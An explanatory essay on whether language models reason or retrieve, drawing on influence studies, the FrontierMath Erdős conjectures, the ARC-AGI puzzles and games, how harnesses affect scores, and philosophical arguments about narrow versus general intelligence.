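Altered problems give only indirect evidence of what a model learned in training. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined the training documents themselves. They studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and estimated how much each document in a sample of the training data had influenced each answer. The sample contained 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Roughly, a document is influential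 if giving it slightly more weight in training would have made the model noticeably more or less likely to produce that answer.

One of the tasks was to calculate the slope of a line. A line through the points (2, 3) and (6, 11) rises by 8 over a horizontal distance of 4, so its slope is 2. If a model has stored the answers to such questions, a document that helps it with this line should help little with another. If it has learned the method, a document that explains the method should help with both.

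Ruis and colleagues found the second pattern for reasoning questions. A document that influenced the answer to one question tended to have a similar influence on others of the same type, and the most influential documents often demonstrated a method, for instance with a formula or a piece of code. For factual questions, such as the height of a mountain, the models relied on mostly different documents each time. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to reasoning is "unlike retrieval".

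This is some of the most direct evidence that models don't simply look up their answers to such questions. But it comes from three simple kinds of mathematics and two models that are small by the standards of 2026. The sample was also a small part of the training data, so it may have missed influential documents. Each document's influence is only an estimate, because retraining the model without each document in turn would be too expensive.

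A later study, *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), changed the training instead of analysing it afterwards. Researchers first trained models on abstract, structured data that contain no facts about the world, then on ordinary text, computer code or mathematics. The early training improved what the models learned later, which suggests that they can learn some general procedures separately from the facts they apply them to.

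### Problems nobody had solved

If nobody has solved a problem, there is no solution to look up, but it can be surprisingly hard to be sure that nobody has. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of those marked as open. Bloom pointed out that it had found existing papers with the solutions, and that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of any. Finding papers that Bloom had missed was impressive retrieval, but GPT-5 hadn't solved the problems itself.

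In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures for a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, picking the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Mathematicians had studied most of them closely for decades, so a forgotten solution is less likely. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a program can check every step.

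Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, but it could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. On a similar test, access to these papers made no difference to accuracy. GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

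Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with Astra, some with bigger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. They tried 56 of the others between two and five times each without success.

One of the five is a question that Erdős first asked in 1931. No two different selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same sum. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, where the largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number can be in a set of n whole numbers with this property. Doubling from 1 gives a set whose largest number is half of 2ⁿ, and the best known method brought this down to about 22 per cent of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that it can never fall below some fixed percentage of 2ⁿ, but Astra disproved this.

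The model had no published proof to repeat. Astra also disproved another conjecture in all six of its attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom think, after a first look, that these disproofs use three different arguments. If the model had been reciting a single stored proof, it would probably have given the same argument each time.

A model could still solve an open problem by retrieving a known method. Adamczewski and Bloom write that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known technique. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes degrees of contamination. At one extreme, the model has seen the solution itself. Closer to the other, it applies or recombines published techniques, which can be legitimate research. Adamczewski and Bloom say experts will need time to decide how new the ideas in these proofs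 are.

The low success rate is just as hard to interpret. A model may find a proof but fail to write it in Lean, because it may first have to prove many standard results that Lean's library lacks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier proof by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

The number of solutions has also risen quickly. As of 29 October, the web page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. OpenAI solved many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs that month. These solutions didn't have to fit Epoch's budget, so they don't show what a model could do for $300. They will also make the test less useful, because later models may learn the published proofs. Epoch can deal with this by leaving out any problem solved before a model's training data end.

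### Are language models retrieval systems?

Kambhampati has called what language models do "approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored item exactly, while a language model builds a plausible continuation of the prompt piece by piece, and the result may not match anything in its training data. He thinks the result can look like reasoning because the training data contain so much human reasoning. He considers language models useful for suggesting ideas and plans but thinks a separate program should check those suggestions. His main evidence is the disguised block puzzles, since renaming the actions shouldn't affect a system that reasons from the rules.

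Chollet gives a more detailed version in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He describes a trained model as a fixed database of facts and millions of small programs for processing text, which it picked up while learning to predict words. A prompt works like an address in this database. If someone asks for a pirate-style explanation of how to sort a list in Python, the model retrieves the facts about sorting, then retrieves and runs a program for talking like a pirate. Chollet compares rewording a prompt to trying different keywords in a Google search.

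One of Chollet's examples is a clear case of looking up an answer. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT replied that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common on the web, and the model repeated the usual answer without accounting for the different numbers. Chollet says companies fix such failures one at a time by adding training examples, so a model may pass a well-known trick question and still fail a small variation on it.

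GPT-4o solved about 95 per cent of the school problems with new numbers, so it was not only repeating stored answers. Neither Kambhampati nor Chollet claims that models do only that. It is still unclear how much a model has to do after it has retrieved something.

| What the system retrieves | What it still has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | Nothing | The total of twenty numbers, from a page that lists it |
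| A method | Apply it to the new case | Column addition |
| Several methods | Choose, adapt and combine them | Many proofs of open conjectures |

A classic search engine can retrieve an answer or a method, but its user has to apply the method. A language model, in Chollet's own description, also runs the program it retrieves. By Levesque's standard, following remembered instructions for column addition counts as adding, so a model that retrieves a method and applies it reliably should count as working out the answer. Column addition works for numbers of any length, but GPT-4 was less reliable on longer sums. Wu and colleagues found that, working step by step, it got 98 per cent of two-digit sums right but only 83 per cent of four-digit ones.

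Ruis and colleagues found that models draw on documents that teach methods. This fits Chollet's description better than their phrase "unlike retrieval" suggests, because he agrees that models store methods. The two sides mostly differ over what to call the use of stored methods. They would disagree in substance about problems the model has no suitable method for, since Chollet writes that a model is "helpless" when shown something with no direct equivalent in its training data.

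This is hard to reconcile with Astra's disproof of a conjecture that had stood for 95 years. One possible defense of Chollet is that the proof may consist of familiar techniques in a new order. That may be true, but it also describes much of what human mathematicians publish. If combining known techniques counts as retrieval, then most research is retrieval, and calling a search engine's work retrieval no longer explains what it lacks.

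The second answer is better. Chollet's claim is about what models can do "on their own", with parameters that stay fixed after training. Astra had many hours, a computer algebra system and a program that checked its proofs. It could try an argument, see where the argument failed and try another. This is problem-space search, and it can succeed even if the first thing Astra retrieves is wrong. Chollet suggested in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 did more than fetch a stored program, because it seemed to search for a suitable sequence of steps while answering. On this view, retrieval may still describe the network itself but not the system built around it.

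Kambhampati's group also treated o1 as a new kind of model, but stressed that it was expensive to run and did not guarantee a correct plan. Both men's original descriptions fit the models of 2023 much better than they fit the systems of 2026.

Nobody has yet shown how far such a system can go without suitable methods in its training data. The Erdős problems can't settle this, because a solver may know every technique a proof needs and still take years to find the right combination. Problems that rely on a rule the solver has never met, but are easy once it finds that rule, would help. Chollet tried to provide such problems with ARC.

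## Which tests show whether a system can take on a task nobody prepared it for?

ARC's coloured grids are easy to score, but they do not resemble the situations in which people usually need intelligence. Other researchers have proposed tests set in kitchens, lecture halls and offices.

### Coffee, a degree and a job

MIRI's *What is AGI?* describes three such tests. In the coffee test, which Ben Goertzel and colleagues proposed in 2012, a robot has to go into an average American house and make coffee. It must find the machine, work out what the buttons do and look through the cupboards for the coffee. The idea came from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who had predicted that nobody would ever build such a robot.

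A search engine will probably find the machine's manual if a guest types in the model number. But the search engine fails the test at the first step, because it relies on the guest to find the machine and read the number.

Goertzel also proposed the robot college student test, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. A search engine could find the reading for every course, but it would fail the essays because it can only return a list of pages by other people.

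Nils Nilsson's employment test checks whether machines could do the jobs people are paid to do. MIRI suggests listing economically important jobs and giving the machine a vocational exam for each. A search engine might find most of the answers to the written part of the lorry driver's exam, but it couldn't attempt the driving part.

MIRI admits that the employment test is a bit unfair, since probably no human could pass a long list of such exams. But a person could train for almost any one of them, so it seems fairer to test whether a machine can learn whichever job it is given.

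Developers can also prepare for all three tests. MIRI gives the example of driving, which seemed to need great intelligence until Google mapped almost every road in the country for its driverless car. A company could similarly scan thousands of kitchens and store the manual for every popular coffee machine. If its robot then made coffee in an unfamiliar house, it would still be doing a task its developers had prepared it for.

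In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng proposes a test that is harder to prepare a system for. The machine would get a computer with a web browser and video calls, and a judge would design several days of work without revealing it in advance. For example, the machine might train as a call centre operator and then take calls while getting feedback. It would pass if it did the work as well as a skilled person.

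A search engine would fail during the training. If the supervisor says to stop offering refunds on opened goods, the engine can look up refund policies, but it can't apply the instruction on the next call.

Ng's test has practical drawbacks. Each attempt takes days, and two judges may set jobs of very different difficulty. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about call centres, so a pass would partly reflect that training. Chollet's puzzles are less realistic, but their designers have more control over what the solver can learn beforehand.

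### One puzzle and its hidden relatives

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of grids, usually two to six, and one further grid whose partner is missing. Each pair shows a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and produce the missing grid. Here is a small invented example, in which letters stand for colours and dots for empty cells:

```
              Before     After

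Example 1     R . . .    . . . .
              . B B .    . B B .
              . B . .    . B . .
              . . . R    . . . .

Example 2     R R R .    R R R .
              . . . .    . . . .
              . . B .    . . . .
              . . B .    . . . .

Test          . G G .    ?
              . G G .
              . . . .
              Y Y . .
```

After the first example, the rule could be to delete red, to clear the corners, or to remove single cells. The second example rules out all three, because a red shape stays, one of its cells is in a corner, and a blue pair disappears. The simplest rule that fits both examples is to keep only the largest shape, so the answer is the green square alone. Green appears in neither example, so a program that had learned only what happens to red and blue couldn't answer.

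Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so a solver can't collect thousands of examples of the same rule. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, keeps some puzzles secret so that people can't store the answers. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports the best scores only on these hidden sets. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, solved 97 and 98 per cent. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, is harder, but at least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training.

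*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how machines caught up. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by problem-space search, trying out combinations of operations that people had written for it. In 2024 a system scored 53.5 per cent using test-time training, in which the system adjusts its own parameters to each new puzzle before answering. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

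The foundation credits part of this progress to models that reason before they answer, and part to preparation. A company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. Even if the hidden puzzles stay secret, the model has then practised on so many like them that it has little left to work out. Google's Gemini 3 showed one sign of such preparation. The testers gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours, but in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's colour code.

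### A small specialist

*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, published by the technology company Cognizant in September 2026, shows how much a system can achieve through preparation alone. It describes a 75-million-parameter model, tiny by current standards, that was trained only on ARC data. The model solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, counting a puzzle as solved if either of its top two answers was right. Training it from scratch and producing its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor.

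The designers built much of what they knew about the puzzles into the system. Its vocabulary is ten colours and four layout symbols, and every cell is labelled with its row and column. The designers recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged the training grids so that the model would learn rules that don't depend on these details. To solve a puzzle, the system tries several transformed versions of it and compares the results. It also uses simple checks to discard any answer that breaks a pattern common to all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between the sizes of the input and output grids.

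This system can't read a sentence or make coffee, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't prove general intelligence. The score is also a little less impressive than it sounds, because Cognizant used public puzzles, and the training data included their worked examples, though not the test answers. The system would rate much lower under Chollet's definition, which counts built-in knowledge and training against a system, but you can't tell how much it had of either from the percentage alone.

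The same approach solved only about 17 per cent of puzzles on ARC-AGI-2. People find that version harder too, taking about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30, so some drop was likely. But Opus 5 lost only seven points between the two versions, which suggests that the small model had learned methods particularly suited to the older puzzles.

Combining specialised systems can also raise scores on ARC puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that searches for short programs to explain each puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. Combined with the winning network from the 2025 competition, which had scored 24 per cent, it reached 31.53 per cent on the competition's leaderboard. The combined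 system can still only solve ARC puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or says what counts as winning.

Suppose a game begins with a white square in a maze, a purple square behind a wall, and a yellow bar along the top. When the player presses a key, the white square moves one cell and the bar gets shorter. After a few more presses, the player guesses that the bar shows how many moves are left. The white square turns purple when it touches a grey dot, and can then pass through the wall. The player has to guess that the aim is to reach the other purple square, and plan a route before the moves run out. A later level might have two walls and two dots, with a detour that makes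 the order matter.

The example is invented, but the real games also introduce an idea on an easy level and combine it with others later. The solver of a puzzle is given the evidence, while the player of a game has to decide what to try and work out the goal. People gave GPS and the search engine their goals.

The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", only things that nearly everyone understands, such as objects, simple shapes, gravity and creatures that pursue goals. Each game also has to differ from the others. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and still be less than half as long as two separate programs. Except on the introductory level, random key presses must not solve a level more than once in 10,000 attempts.

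Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55 and reserves the last 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten completed every level the first time they played it.

ARC Prize scores a system by how many actions it needs compared with these first-time players. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, the system's score for the level is

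$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above 1. For h, the designers rank the people who completed the level by their number of actions and take the one in the middle. If two people share the middle, they take the one who needed more actions. A system that uses twice as many actions gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that uses ten times as many would get 1 per cent. In practice, ARC Prize stops a system after five times the human number to save money.

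Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. Suppose a system matches the human player on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third, and never completes the fourth. It scores

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.25}{15} = 25\%$$

Counting actions penalises a system that tries everything, as Levin's procedure does. But only moves in the game count, so a system can calculate for as long as it likes between moves. The score covers just one of the resources that MIRI's definition would include. It also leaves out how the player reached the solution. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that recordings of human play can reveal strategies, failures and the points at which players revised their ideas.

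The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two people in ten solved each game, not that an average person would score 100. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent

When the test launched in March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, with 0.50 per cent on the hidden games. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a much simpler system, a small image-processing network that learned by trial and error, had scored 12.58 per cent on an earlier preview, although the preview games were different.

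ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked into why the models did so badly. The testers wrote out a correct strategy for every public game, had other models compare it with the tested models' recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. The tested models often recognized what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. In the invented maze, such a model might see that the bar shrinks with every move and conclude that the aim is to empty it.

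*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) notes that by the end of June the best verified score was still only 1.5 per cent, for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent on 24 July. Anthropic hasn't explained the jump, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted training a plausible factor. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

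ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Astra described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. In the 1960s Ernst and Newell had to write such a description for every puzzle they gave GPS, whereas Astra wrote its own for hidden games that came with no instructions. This is much stronger evidence that a system can handle unfamiliar tasks than any score on a fixed set of exam questions.

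Newer models have come out since, including Astra 6.2, Sol 6.2 and Gemini Neon, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentioned in *AI #196* in late November. But with the more generous harness, the test has almost no room left to show an improvement. Case and Danger already discuss an ARC-AGI-4, meant to test open-ended innovation.

### What does the harness add?

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, but both come from hidden games and the same model, so the difference isn't due to the games or the model's parameters. A model has no memory between requests, and the harness determines what information it receives each time.

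ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it selects. OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness of the time deleted a model's private reasoning after every action. The model kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes 4,096 characters, so the record held about forty grids at most, while a single late level can take a person fifty actions.

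OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the model's reasoning and the other, called compaction, to summarise old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. The Provider Adapter harness, with which Astra scored 99.9 per cent, also keeps the reasoning and uses compaction.

NVIDIA first built its harness, AVO, for a different job, speeding up programs that run on graphics processors. According to NVIDIA, the two main additions to an ordinary coding agent are a persistent memory, which stores earlier results and reasoning, and a supervisor, which detects repeated failures and can redirect the agent. With Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100 per cent.

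| Harness | What it adds | Model | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes the model chooses to keep | Astra | Hidden | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Past reasoning, summaries of old material | Astra | Hidden | 99.9% |
| AVO | Persistent memory, a supervisor | Opus 5 | Public | 100% |
| Replay | Recorded moves of human players | None needed | Public | 100% |

ARC Prize itself released the last of these as a warning. It is a lookup table like Block's, and it gets a perfect score on the public games.

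Many other high scores come from these public games. The makers of a harness called Schema claim about 99 per cent with models they left unchanged. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness in which Opus 5 keeps a log of everything that has happened and writes small programs to search it. Opus 5 wrote 734 of these programs over the 25 games. The developers reported these results themselves.

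Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, is more cautious about a similar result. With a harness that includes a verification step, GPT-5.6 Sol solved every public game and scored about 99 per cent. But the model came out after the games did, and nobody had tested the set-up on hidden games, so Rodionov claims only that the public set no longer distinguishes between good systems.

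A result from the software company Agno supports this caution. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that a cheaper model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 96.42 per cent after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the games. This is a useful way to share knowledge, but a model with a manual no longer has to discover the rules, and a search engine could have fetched the manual.

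### Who deserves the credit?

One could credit Astra itself with most of the 99.9 per cent score. The adapter preserves and summarises Astra's reasoning, but it contains no hints about walls, bars or goals. Sol had the same two kinds of help in July and reached only 38.3 per cent on easier games, so most of the difference must come from Astra.

The case for crediting the whole system starts from another of ARC Prize's results. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with the reasoning setting at "none". It scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness with the most reasoning allowed. The adapter had so little private reasoning to preserve at the "none" setting that most of its benefit presumably came from keeping a good record of the game. A person would also play badly if they forgot their plans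 after every move, and we don't usually count a person's memory as outside help.

The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. People first got models to reason step by step by adding prompts. OpenAI later built the idea into o1, and people have since credited it to the model. If the same happens with memory, Astra's successor might score 99.9 per cent "alone" without doing anything differently. The whole system is therefore more stable to judge than the model, provided the testers say what it includes.

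When ARC Prize launched the games, its main worry was that machines would get credit for the intelligence of harness designers. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried these on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. ARC Prize concluded that such gains don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The example is less clear, because the game with the big gain wasn't one of the three the researchers had worked on, so the harness did carry over to some new games, though not reliably.

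The AVO result is also open to both readings. NVIDIA moved its agent from graphics processors to games while keeping its memory and supervisor, which suggests that both are generally useful. But its engineers wrote a new interface for the games and took several ideas for it from VISTA, a harness that others had already used on the games. NVIDIA also warns against crediting AVO with the rise from 30 to 100 per cent, because the lower score came from ARC Prize's test with different settings and the higher one from the public games.

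A reasonable way to divide the credit is to try the harness on tasks its designers never saw. If it still helps, the designers have built a generally useful memory or supervisor. If it doesn't, they probably solved part of the original tasks themselves. Astra's result does well by this standard because the games were hidden and OpenAI's products use the same settings for ordinary work. But OpenAI had studied the public games closely by July, and outsiders can't tell whether Astra trained on similar ones.

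### What would a fair test need?

Hidden tasks are the most important control. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one winner of its competition, in which small models play games the entrants can't see, found that results on the public games were a poor predictor of leaderboard results. Hidden tasks work better when they also differ in kind from the published ones, because a company could otherwise train on millions of imitations of the published tasks. Ng's test allows more variety than a set of games can, because the judge may choose any job.

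Test games are hard to keep secret when the models being tested are commercial, because these models run on their makers' computers and every hidden game ARC Prize gives them passes through the company's systems. ARC Prize accepts this small risk for the 55 games it uses to test them. It guards only its competition games more closely, but the winning entries there so far have used models small enough to run locally, so the strongest models don't take the most secure test.

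Developers also have to stop helping the system once anyone has seen the task. Testers can enforce this by collecting the model, the prompt and the harness beforehand and letting developers change nothing until scoring is finished. If an engineer watches a failed attempt at the maze and adds "touch the grey dots first" to the prompt, the next attempt measures the engineer's insight. The system may rewrite its own notes or programs any number of times, because the test is meant to measure that too.

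Comparing models requires a common harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, a large improvement on Sol's 7.8 per cent. After Astra's launch, many people instead compared Sol's score with the 99.9 per cent that Astra achieved on a different harness.

A harness shared by all models can still favor some of them, as OpenAI's complaint about deleted reasoning shows. A model trained to rely on its earlier thoughts loses more when the harness discards them. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize did for Astra, avoids having to decide which is the true one. Running several models in each harness would be better still, because readers could see how much the model and the harness each contribute.

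Finally, testers should report the cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes an observer who finds OpenAI's changes acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." Astra scored 62.7 per cent at a cost of $26,098, or about $475 a game, and 99.9 per cent at a cost of $18,817, or about $342 a game. The higher score cost less because Astra needed less text to play. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles for competition entries, or about 42 cents a puzzle.

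These sums leave out the cost of training the model. Cognizant's four hours include training, so its small model looks expensive next to an entry that counts only the cost of answering, even though Cognizant's total cost was far lower. A full account would list preparation costs separately and show how much of the preparation was for this test. A model that a company spent millions training to write software, and nothing training on games, would have a better claim to have succeeded unprepared than one trained for a few hundred dollars on nothing but ARC puzzles.

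## Is there a sharp line between narrow and general?

Even when testers carefully separate preparation from performance, someone still has to decide how many unfamiliar tasks, and what kinds, a system must manage to count as general. Some philosophers think any such decision is arbitrary. If they are right, calling a search engine narrow might reflect people's values more than facts about search engines.

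### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, which places AI on a scale from narrow AI up through human-level AI to superintelligence.

Intelligence can be defined, as Legg and Hutter do, by the goals a system can achieve in its environments, and it is more general the wider the range of both. Even a very simple system can achieve some goals in some environments, and no finite system could achieve every goal in every environment, so generality is a matter of degree.

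General intelligence has many dimensions because goals and environments vary so much. To reduce them to one number, someone has to divide tasks into types, score the system on each type, and decide how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no uniquely correct way to do this. Under one model, a system might have an intelligence of 3.56, while under an equally plausible model it might have a very different score.

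This would matter less if a single ability lay behind success at every kind of task, because researchers could then measure that ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such an ability exists, even in people. Working out the shapes of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this uses the same ability as solving word puzzles. IQ scores may be informative about people because skill at such puzzles may go along with other skills in humans. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think this makes them generally intelligent.

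Chilson and Schwitzgebel also don't accept humans as a neutral standard. People quickly fail at almost everything in the deep sea or in midair, and they can't detect electrical fields in water. Concluding that a self-driving car lacks general intelligence because it does badly in a chess tournament may be as unfair as a dolphin judging humans by how badly they do in the sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that "there is no sharp break between the narrow and the general" and propose giving up the usual division into narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence.

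One could object that people can work in the deep sea because they have built submarines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that building them took many people many years, and that any one of those people would drown without the submarine. But an engineer who has never been underwater can learn enough to help design a submarine, while a self-driving car can't contribute anything to a chess program.

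The argument still leaves room for calling some systems narrow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list Google's search engine as an example of narrow AI, along with Deep Blue and self-driving cars. They also say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If so, the comparison hardly depends on which metric we choose. They don't say the same about search engines, but the reasoning seems to apply to them too.

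### Grading performance and breadth

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, avoid a single scale by grading how well a system performs separately from how wide its range is. The group includes Shane Legg, who helped devise universal intelligence. They gave these examples in 2023:

| Level | Compared with people | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | No comparison | Calculator | Online services where people do the work |
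| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | In the top 10 per cent of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | In the top 1 per cent | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, a chess program | None yet |

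Morris and colleagues don't classify search engines. In their scheme, a program can be both superhuman and narrow, and a search engine arguably belongs in that category with Stockfish, because nobody could sort through billions of pages by hand.

However, the table has only two columns for breadth. A narrow system does "a clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A program that could competently do a third of all office jobs but couldn't learn another wouldn't clearly fit either column. Morris and colleagues say that their placements are approximate and that unambiguous placement would require a standard set of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reply that whoever chose the set would be deciding how to weight the tasks.

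Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) did choose weights in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They divide this into ten abilities, based on a theory psychologists use to design intelligence tests, and make each ability worth 10% of the total score.

| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
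|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The equal weights are a choice. GPT-5 would score 66 per cent if the first four abilities counted double, and 50 per cent if the three kinds of memory did instead. The arbitrariness that worries Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore affects the exact score, and it can decide a close comparison between systems with different strengths. But GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every row, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

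A classic search engine would probably do well on the first row, which includes questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, if the testers accepted its top page as an answer. Because its crawler can save pages word for word, it might also earn a few marks for storing new memories, where GPT-5 has none. It would get little or nothing for planning, following a film or recognising speech. It would score higher than GPT-5 overall only if most of the marks were for exact storage.

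Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a search tool can hide a model's weak memory. The model may look up facts because it can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and web search doesn't give it a lasting memory of its own experience. For example, a model with web access can find this year's tax rates but may not retain a correction you made to its arithmetic yesterday.

This warning is reasonable for web search but harder to apply to a system that searches its own notes. If the system writes down a user's correction and reads it before the next calculation, it has something like a memory, much as a forgetful person does with a diary. The note is a poor substitute for memory only if the system can't find it when it needs it or can't use it to do better.

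The scores also stop at the level of a well-educated adult, so a system that could prove new theorems would score no higher in mathematics than GPT-5 did. This keeps an exceptional skill from making up for a missing one, so a system could surpass every living mathematician and still fall short of AGI because it forgets conversations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* says that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using the literature on human testing, though Hendrycks and colleagues do use it.

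### Do the goalposts keep moving?

Defenders of AI often complain about the "AI effect", in which a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a remark attributed to John McCarthy, who named the field: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

Chess is the usual example of a task once taken as a sign of intelligence, but search may be another. The psychologist Anna Ivanova says in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* that before encyclopedias and the internet, people considered having many facts in your head a hallmark of intelligence. Someone in 1900 might well have called a machine intelligent if it could find a page on carburettors and then one on medieval land law.

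Chollet replied in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the complaint about moving goalposts confuses a process with its product. Deep Blue's skill at chess was the product, and its engineers' work was the process. On this view, both the people who expected a chess champion to be generally intelligent and those who later complained about moving goalposts mistook skill at chess for the ability to acquire skills.

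The reply works well for Deep Blue and for search engines, whose makers did most of the relevant work. But a critic could use it to dismiss any success, because every machine has makers. In fairness, critics should say in advance what a machine would have to do to change their minds.

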